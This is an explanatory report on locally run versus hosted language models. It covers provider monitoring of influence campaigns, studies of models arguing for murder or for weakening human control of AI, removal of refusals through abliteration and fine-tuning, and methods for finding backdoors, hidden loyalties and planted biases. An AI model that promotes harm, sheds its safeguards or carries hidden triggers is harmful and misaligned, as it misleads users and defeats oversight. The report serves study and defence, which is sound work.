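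How much local users favor a model for being pleasant probably depends on what they use it for. Members of r/LocalLLaMA run their own tests, point out when a developer seems to have picked flattering benchmark results, and report when a highly rated model fails. They would soon replace a model that praises a programmer's plan and then writes broken code. Bad advice about a marriage is much harder to detect, and a user who can't check it may judge the model mainly by how pleasant it is to talk to.

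## What is lost when nobody monitors the conversation

Users often can't tell that a chatbot is giving them bad advice, but a company that hosts a model sees many conversations and may notice a pattern. It can then block a reply, offer help, close an account or publish what it found. People who run a model at home lose these safeguards. How much this matters to them depends on whom each safeguard protects, because providers also look for harm that users do to other people.

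### What providers look for

Filters check requests and replies and block some of them. They can protect the user from a dangerous answer, or protect other people from what the user might do with it. Filters can also serve the provider or a government, as Moonshot's block on many posts critical of China may do.

Responses to people in crisis protect the user more directly. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to professional help if they express suicidal intent, and admitted that this can become less reliable in long conversations. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, staff review the conversation and may close the account or, when the danger looks imminent, tell the police. At the time, the company did not report self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

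The most detailed public documents concern influence operations, in which people hide who they are to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one in which the company banned a group of accounts used to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Investigators followed the posts to the institute's website, where they checked 36 articles linked to named experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The website also ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) partly confirms OpenAI's account, reporting that some researchers say the institute falsely listed them as members. The institute denies the accusation.

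A provider can make connections that outsiders would probably miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another case, in which one user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, so to a reader they would have looked like the work of six people who happened to agree. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, and OpenAI thinks this depended more on each account's number of followers than on the text.

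### Whose interests the monitoring serves

Bans like these mainly protect the people who read the posts, since the person typing the prompts already knows what the posts are for. Losing this monitoring therefore doesn't make local users more exposed to persuasion by their own model, although they and everyone else may encounter more covert accounts online.

Publishing the results can also help the provider. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that probably came from China. In one case study, OpenAI linked an operation to an X account that had posted about the theft of ChatGPT data. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how debates about AI turn out. Fake accounts are deceptive whomever they criticise, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI chose which accounts to investigate.

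| Measure | Protects the user from the model | Protects others from the user | Serves the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | When they stop a harmful reply | When they stop dangerous instructions or propaganda | Avoids scandal and trouble with governments |
| Crisis responses | Yes, this is their main purpose | When staff act on a threat | Reduces the risk of lawsuits |
| Bans on influence accounts | Hardly at all | Yes, mainly the people who read the posts | Protects its reputation, and sometimes deters attacks on it |
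| Public reports | Only if they describe faults in the model | Yes, by warning readers and social media companies | Shows it acting responsibly |

Watching for faults in the model itself, which let OpenAI withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, protects users from the model most directly.

None of this monitoring guards against persuasion that the provider wants. OpenAI defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. Secretly telling its own chatbot to favour a policy would fit that definition, but the company would have to investigate itself. Its monitoring could even make the persuasion more effective. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, deleting arguments that sounded forced presumably made the hidden slant harder to notice.

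### What a local user goes without

Some crisis responses come from training, so an ordinary downloaded model may still suggest a helpline to someone who mentions suicide. But if it doesn't, or if it gradually starts to agree that things are hopeless, no company can notice and correct it.

Users can install their own filters. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a free model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI publishes a similar one, gpt-oss-safeguard. Each needs memory and computing time on top of what the main model uses. Nobody seems to have counted how many people use such filters at home, but complaints about "paternalistic" filters on r/LocalLLaMA suggest that enthusiasts rarely do. A parent setting up a model for a child has more reason to install one. People who install a filter for themselves can also turn it off, and may do so when they most need it.

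Laws on companion chatbots mostly depend on someone operating the service. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. It defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. New York's law also places its duties on operators.

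These definitions could cover a company that sells a companion app, even if the model runs entirely on the customer's phone. They fit poorly when a woman downloads weights from one place and a free general-purpose application from another, then writes her own instructions for a companion. She may be the nearest thing to an operator. Someone could argue that the application's developer or the person who published an altered model made the companion available to her, but perhaps neither intended to offer one. Even if a court accepted the argument, neither could watch for a crisis, because they never receive the conversations.

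### Models that agree to argue for harm

An unaltered local model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but these may not cover persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would argue for harmful aims when told to. They wrote 100 statements in each of six groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and acts such as murder and torture.

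For each statement, the researchers told a model to persuade a user that it was true or right. GPT-4o played the user, who began by strongly disagreeing, and the conversation lasted three rounds. GPT-4o also judged whether each message tried to persuade. The researchers counted these attempts but did not measure whether they worked, partly because testing such arguments on real people would be unethical.

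Every model argued for all the harmless statements. Most also argued for controversial claims and conspiracy theories. The table shows how they handled the most harmful group, statements urging the user to do things like commit murder.

| Model | Weights | Response to the most harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | Refused almost always |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | Often replied without refusing or arguing for the harm |
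| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | Refused almost always |
| Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Argued for about 30% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | Argued for most |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | Argued for most, Gemini especially |

GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 harmful aims but refused every request for direct help with the same acts. For example, it would often try to persuade someone to kill but would not help plan the killing. Kowal and colleagues conclude that safeguards against helping with harm don't reliably stop a model from promoting it, and that developers should test for this separately.

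GPT-4o played several roles in the study, which could have distorted the result. When the researchers changed the model that judged the messages and the one that played the user, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 74%. Human reviewers agreed with the original judge on 84% of a sample of messages, and on 77% of those about the most harmful aims.

The small Llama model, which runs on an ordinary laptop, refused far more often than GPT-4o did, which suggests that hosted models aren't always safer. The researchers reached the closed models through developer interfaces, so the ChatGPT and Gemini apps might have blocked more. The study also didn't test whether a provider would later notice the conversations and ban the account.

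The test is weaker evidence of how a local model affects its owner, because each model was explicitly told to persuade. Few people would tell their own model to recruit them into a terrorist group. The risk is greater for someone using a chatbot that another person set up, such as a role-play character whose instructions the user hasn't read.

Some hosted models have since become less likely to argue for harmful aims, and others more likely. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for fewer than 10% of the most harmful aims, while Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them. Gemini's rate was about 90% on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one. Earlier releases of Gemini Pro also varied widely. The researchers didn't retest any open-weight models, so their results don't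 cover the models people are likely to download now.

Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent this. Kowal and colleagues got past the checks on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and used it to fine-tune GPT-4o. The model's refusal rate on the most harmful aims fell from 9–39%, depending on the type of harm, to 2% or less.

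Samuel Hunter's account of abliterated models congratulating users on plans for an attack is anecdotal. The NPR report published by WYSU doesn't say how many models Hunter tried, how often they responded this way, or how they responded to harmless plans. Many ordinary chatbots respond enthusiastically to almost any plan, so a model with its refusals removed may just be responding the same way to plans it would once have rejected. The optimism Fafuła found in abliterated models is consistent with Hunter's account, but it was about share prices.

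In a proper test, researchers would describe the same troubling plans to a model and its abliterated version, and raters who don't know which model wrote each reply would score how encouraging it is. Some of the plans would need to be ones the original doesn't refuse, so that any change in tone could be separated from the loss of refusals.

### Covert accounts on a home computer

People who never use a local model can still read what one has written. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether four small models could run political accounts on ordinary computer hardware. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion weights, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google includes in Chrome. None of them was an uncensored version.

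Olejnik wrote eight characters, ranging from far left to far right, each with a set tone and style. The models replied as each character to 180 Reddit discussions, answering the original post in half of the tests and a comment that had changed the original poster's mind in the other half. They produced 11,520 replies, and none of the models refused.

When a test finds no refusals in *n* tries, statisticians often estimate the highest plausible refusal rate as 3/*n*:

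3 / 11,520 ≈ 0.026%

The estimated limit is about one refusal in 3,840 replies. This assumes that the replies are independent, but they reused the same eight characters and 180 discussions, so the true limit is less certain. The estimate also applies only to this task. Arguing for a political position is legal and often harmless, so there would be little reason for a model to refuse. The deception comes from posting the reply as though a real person had written it, which the model can't detect.

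The characters were fairly consistent, typically scoring just over 4 out of 5 for matching their descriptions. They also became more extreme in an argument. Depending on the model, between 42% and 64% of the far-left and far-right characters' replies to the original post were strongly partisan, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to the persuasive comment. The choice of character mattered more than the choice of model.

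One of the tested models, Qwen3-30B, scored all the replies, including its own. No people read them, and Olejnik didn't measure whether they would persuade anyone. The study shows only that a person with a good home computer can produce this kind of material cheaply and without a provider noticing.

There is some evidence that propaganda operations already use local models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that had set up more than 300 websites that year, many of them posing as local news outlets. The security company identified two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B that the network probably ran on its own servers to write articles. One article ended with the model's note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". No model provider helped to find this, so investigators can catch some operations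 from the text that those operations publish.

Olejnik wants defenders to concentrate on detecting automated accounts by their behavior, since restricting access to models won't help once the weights are public. He suggests looking for accounts whose manner stays unusually constant from one subject to the next. The study didn't test how well this would separate automated accounts from people with strong opinions.

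Easily generated text may also make less difference than it seems, because covert accounts still need readers. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The Russian network reached more people, with help from influencers who repeated its stories.

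### What monitoring costs and misses

A provider can notice a crisis or a covert campaign only if it can examine private conversations, and many people run a model locally mainly to prevent that. A woman asking about an abortion where it is illegal might reasonably fear a record of the conversation more than a bad answer.

Monitoring can also discourage people from asking legitimate questions. A father who finds extremist videos on his son's phone might want to know how recruiters win teenagers over, but hesitate to type the question into a service that could flag him. WYSU notes that users complain about hosted models refusing innocuous requests, and that models without refusals have some legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate possible attacks. No one knows how often people keep quiet because of monitoring. In Zufferey's survey, more than half of the people who used only hosted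 chatbots had never told one anything about their mental health, but they may have had other reasons.

Providers also miss a lot. The Russians who promoted the Burke Institute hid their location to get around OpenAI's ban on users in Russia. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation that returned a year after the company exposed it and also used other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that people the company bans increasingly seem to use several models, and that many requests could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. For example, a request to translate a leaflet looks much the same whether it comes from a charity or a covert campaign.

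Refusing a request may not prevent the harm either. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Even when a provider catches an operation, it sees only the part that passes through its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

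These failures weaken the case for monitoring, but some of the same examples also support it. The refusal didn't stop the campaign against Takaichi, but the public knows about the campaign largely because its organiser kept using a service whose provider could see the requests.

### Why so little is known about local use

Hosted providers can measure what people do with their models, as Anthropic did for political conversations with Claude. No comparable figures exist for local models. WYSU points out that developers of local models can't see what users ask. Its report instead offers anecdotes, including X users who said they made pornography with altered models and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one.

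Anecdotes show that something happens, but not how often. Suppose researchers learn of five people whom a local model encouraged to harm themselves. That is one known case per 10,000 people if 50,000 people discuss personal problems with local models, but one per million if 5 million do. Download counts can't show which rate is closer because they don't record what people talked about. The number of cases is also uncertain, because the user may be the only person who ever sees the conversation.

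The missing data also distort comparisons between hosted and local models. OpenAI's reports describe people who used ChatGPT, which can make it look as though most abuse happens on hosted services. Some of the evidence on local use comes from hosted conversations. According to the reports the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit, teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. An operator who used only local models would not have given OpenAI this evidence.

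The gap between what researchers know about hosted companion chatbots and what they know about local ones may grow. Starting in July 2027, California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those reports won't cover models that people run at home.

Researchers could ask users of local models to donate their conversations, which would be easy for people whose application already keeps a log. The researchers could remove names before sharing the text and compare it with similar donations from users of hosted models. But people who chose a local model for privacy may be the least willing to take part, and those who discuss the most sensitive subjects would probably be missing from the results.

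## What users can test and correct for themselves

People who run a model locally can keep its weights and settings fixed, question it as often as they like and modify it. They can in principle detect and correct a political lean, but a convincing test takes hundreds of answers, and a correction that works on one question may fail on another.

### Comparing a model with itself

It is hard to judge whether a single answer is neutral because people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. In a paired test, the user instead compares the model's answers to two requests that differ only in the side they favour, such as one for the best case for raising the minimum wage and one for the best case against. If the model consistently writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other across many pairs, it leans towards the side that gets the fuller answers.

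Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used this method on six models, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. An AI grader judged whether the model engaged equally well with both requests in each pair. Four models, including two of Anthropic's own, treated 94% to 97% of pairs even-handedly. GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 Maverick, the only open-weight model, scored 66%.

The grader was also one of Anthropic's models, although GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't fulfill the request. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such an answer as unequal treatment.

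A model's tone can also differ even when it helps equally. It might write equally long essays on Obama and Reagan but sound warmer about one of them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) therefore measures helpfulness and sentiment separately.

Anthropic has published its test requests and grading instructions, which a home user could reuse. They mostly cover American politics and test one reply at a time. The user would need to keep the model file, chat template, system prompt and randomness setting the same, and start a new conversation for each request so that one answer doesn't affect the next.

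The format of the questions matters too. Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but some models say yes to almost anything, so testers need to pair each statement with its opposite. Open-ended answers are closer to normal use, which is why OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* relies on them. OpenAI's test excludes web search, so a home user who normally has search switched on would need to test the model with and without it.

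Someone also has to grade the open-ended answers, and a person with strong political views may grade them badly. A second model could help. Standard test questions reveal little about the person asking them, so the user could send the answers to a hosted model without giving up much privacy.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a tester makes 100 requests for each side, and the model answers favourably 62 times for one side and 50 times for the other. (These numbers are invented.) The gap is 12 points, but the wording of a model's answers is partly random, so a second test would give a somewhat different gap. The usual 95% margin of error is:

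margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n is the number of answers for each side:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.14

The 14-point margin is larger than the 12-point gap, so the test hasn't shown a lean. With 400 answers per side and the same rates, the margin would fall to about 7 points, and the 12-point gap would be good evidence of a lean. To detect a 5-point gap, the tester would need about 750 answers per side.

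This formula assumes that the answers are independent of each other. Asking 20 questions 20 times each also produces 400 answers, but if the model nearly always treats a given question the same way, the tester has mostly learned about 20 questions. A standard adjustment is:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

m is the number of times the tester asks each question, and r is how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If m is 20 and r is 0.3, the 400 answers give only as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 60 independent answers, and the margin grows to about 18 points. Asking 400 different questions once each would give a much smaller margin.

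The phrasing of a request can make a large difference. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination of model, topic and language, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. They measured where the neutral passages fell between the same model's passages for and against the position.

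Most of the variation (88%) was among the ten neutral passages a model wrote on the same topic in the same language, in response to requests that differed in wording, format and emphasis. Setting the models' randomness to zero hardly changed this. Ten passages were also too few to measure one model's lean reliably on one topic in one language. Someone who asks a model two or three questions about immigration therefore learns very little about its lean.

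A laptop that takes 30 seconds per answer would need nearly seven hours to complete a test with 800 answers. It could run the test overnight, but few people would do that before asking the model for help with a letter.

### Looking for the lean inside the weights

Anyone can run a paired test on a hosted chatbot, although the provider might update the model partway through. Having the weights also lets a researcher examine the model's internals. Tam (2026) did this in *The Amplifying Mirror* with Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

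Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model, recorded its internal numbers at each of its 32 layers, and trained simple classifiers to predict the author's party from those numbers. Given one tweet by a Republican and one by a Democrat, the classifier for layer 18 would tell which was which about 94% of the time. When Tam instead prompted the model to name the author's party, its answer was right 64% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the model's internal numbers contain more information about partisanship than its answers do.

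Tam then removed this partisan direction while the model completed 150 political sentences. This is similar to abliteration, but it acts during each reply and doesn't change the weights. The results were uneven. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical description, but it described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative view. A sentence about repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

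Tam offers three possible reasons. The lean may be spread throughout the weights, it may involve several directions, or later layers may restore what the edit removed. Tam's table of examples leaves out the unaltered model's completions, so readers can't tell how much the edit changed the output.

Strengthening the direction could reverse the model's position on a policy. It also made the model invent quotations and attribute them to real politicians and doctors whose views fitted the new slant. Removing the direction didn't reliably prevent such inventions. In one case, the model added a false byline with a real commentator's name, a date and a time. A user who steers a model towards balance could therefore get less accurate answers that seem better sourced.

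### System prompts, fine-tuning and internal steering

| Correction | What it takes | Main advantage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few sentences | Quick to write, change and remove | The model may not always follow it, and a specific prompt works only for a lean the user has noticed |
| Fine-tuning | Many examples, a suitable computer and some skill | Changes the model's habits, with no need for a standing instruction | Can add the trainer's own slant and change unrelated behaviour |
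| Internal steering | A known direction and software that can apply it | Needs no examples of better answers once someone has found the direction | Works unevenly, and each direction fits one model |

Users can start with the system prompt. Anthropic uses one that asks Claude to give balanced information and avoid loaded terms, and reports that it makes a "substantial difference" but isn't foolproof. A home user could copy the published wording, though a small model may follow it less well. A more specific prompt, such as Ko's four sentences about Taiwan, helps only if the user already knows about the bias.

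Fine-tuning takes more preparation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of political prompts and labelled each training example with its editorial perspective, in the hope that asking for the label "UNBIASED" later would produce more even-handed answers. It included a control version with shuffled labels to check whether the labels themselves made a difference. A hobbyist could use the same method, but would still have to decide what counts as unbiased. Well-meant training can also have side effects, as it did when researchers made models warmer.

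Internal steering takes a lot of time and computing to develop. Tam spent over 1,000 hours working out the method, then used a data-centre graphics chip, about 7 terabytes of disk space and more than 50 hours of computing. Much of this went into mapping every layer. The resulting direction is only a list of 4,096 numbers, so if someone published it, other people with the same model could reuse it without repeating this work.

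Researchers also have to choose how to score a correction. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which steers models in several languages, uses:

reduction in bias = |bias before| − |bias after|

If a model's bias goes from −4 to +1, the reduction is 4 − 1 = 3. If it goes from −4 to +4, the reduction is zero, because the correction has only reversed the lean. The study also checks the length, coherence and vocabulary of the answers, but a fluent answer with an invented quotation could do well on all of these.

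Finding a pattern inside a model doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour linked to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a harmless trigger switched the language of the reply. Some internal patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch.

After correcting a model, users should repeat the paired test with questions they didn't use to design the correction. Otherwise they may fix the model's answers about the minimum wage but not its answers about housing. They could also mistake answers they agree with for balanced ones and stop adjusting the model.

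### Leans that a test can miss

A user who tests a model in one language may miss a bias that appears only in another. When Amayuelas and colleagues set aside the variation within each combination tested, language accounted for 62% of the remaining differences and the choice of model for 12%. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no single adjustment would correct a model's answers in a language such as Thai. The researchers translated each phrase only once, so some of the effect may come from the particular translations. Ko found that answers about Taiwan depended on the Chinese script used, which suggests that users may need more than one test even within a single language.

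Comparing models won't reveal a bias they all share. In a separate check, an AI judge found that the same 11 models treated 14.5% of paired requests unequally. The unequal treatment was worst for gender, immigration and climate change, and ran in the same direction in every model. Someone who switched between these models might see similar answers and mistake the agreement for neutrality.

Political bias can also affect answers on topics that don't seem political. When Tam steered Llama to the left and asked for the best places to move to in the United States, it suggested cities such as Austin and Portland. When steered to the right, it suggested Oklahoma City and Omaha. Its advice about cars hardly changed. A paired test about taxes and abortion would not check advice about where to live.

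A model can also be biased against just one person. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk and behave normally otherwise. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. A user who never asked about Musk would see nothing unusual.

Other hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor could pass hundreds of them.

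### How well researchers find planted behaviour

Researchers measure detection by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether an investigator can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. An AI investigator could question each model at length and then make ten guesses.

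With chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals did less well. The investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make the user emotionally attached, because these appeared in ordinary replies. That is encouraging for home users, since such habits would affect them every day. The scepticism about AI regulation appeared only in discussions of specific laws, and in one version of the model the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone.

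Hughes and colleagues tested searches for hidden triggers on models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The most successful search tried about 24,000 pieces of text and ranked them by how often they set off the unwanted behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. However, a home user would usually lack two advantages present in these tests. The researchers had put the true trigger on the list, and the search relied on the investigator knowing which behaviour to look for.

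They also found that some planted behaviours shifted a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10 points. Such a shift could be a warning sign, but abliteration alone can change the score by several points.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger or the behaviour it causes. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, a range that includes many models that run on laptops, and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it is more likely to miss a political lean, which produces many different responses.

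Another approach is to train a trusted model to imitate the suspect one on ordinary requests, then look for requests where the two still differ internally. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that this gave clear signals for planted backdoors. It worked less well for political censorship in two Chinese models released by companies. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it ranked relevant requests, the method scored 0.30 or 0.54 for Qwen2.5, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, but only about 0.22 for DeepSeek. A random order would score about 0.16. Each check requires training a whole model, and the researchers warn that a clean result doesn't prove the suspect model has no hidden behavior.

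*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that feeding a model's answers back to it exposed backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a home user could try it.

Deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find than a bias learned from ordinary text. But *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that a trigger learned during a model's first round of training may use the model's normal internal mechanisms, so tools that look for unusual internal activity could miss it. These studies also don't estimate how many of the models people download contain planted behaviour.

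### Published training data and shared tests

With most models, a tester who finds a bias can't trace its source. Amayuelas and colleagues couldn't do so for any of their 11 models because they had no access to the training data. Testers can in principle trace a bias in fully open models such as Ai2's OLMo. One version of OLMo 3 has 7 billion weights, which is small enough to run without a large computer.

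Published training data can reveal things that questioning a model doesn't. In Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), testers who questioned a model found its hidden loyalty to a politician only if they knew which politician it favoured, but an AI check of the training data flagged planted examples. Nobody could read all the text used to train a language model, but a user could search it for a topic or check the much smaller set of examples used in post-training. This would still miss traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, as in the owl experiment.

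Few users probably test their models for political lean, since bias rarely came up in the r/LocalLLaMA and Hugging Face discussions that were studied. The studies didn't count how many users run such tests.

One careful tester can publish results that apply to everyone who runs the same file with the same template and settings, because they all have the same weights. Those results stay valid for as long as people keep the file. But testers would have to test the quantised versions that people use, and finish before enthusiasts move on to the next release.
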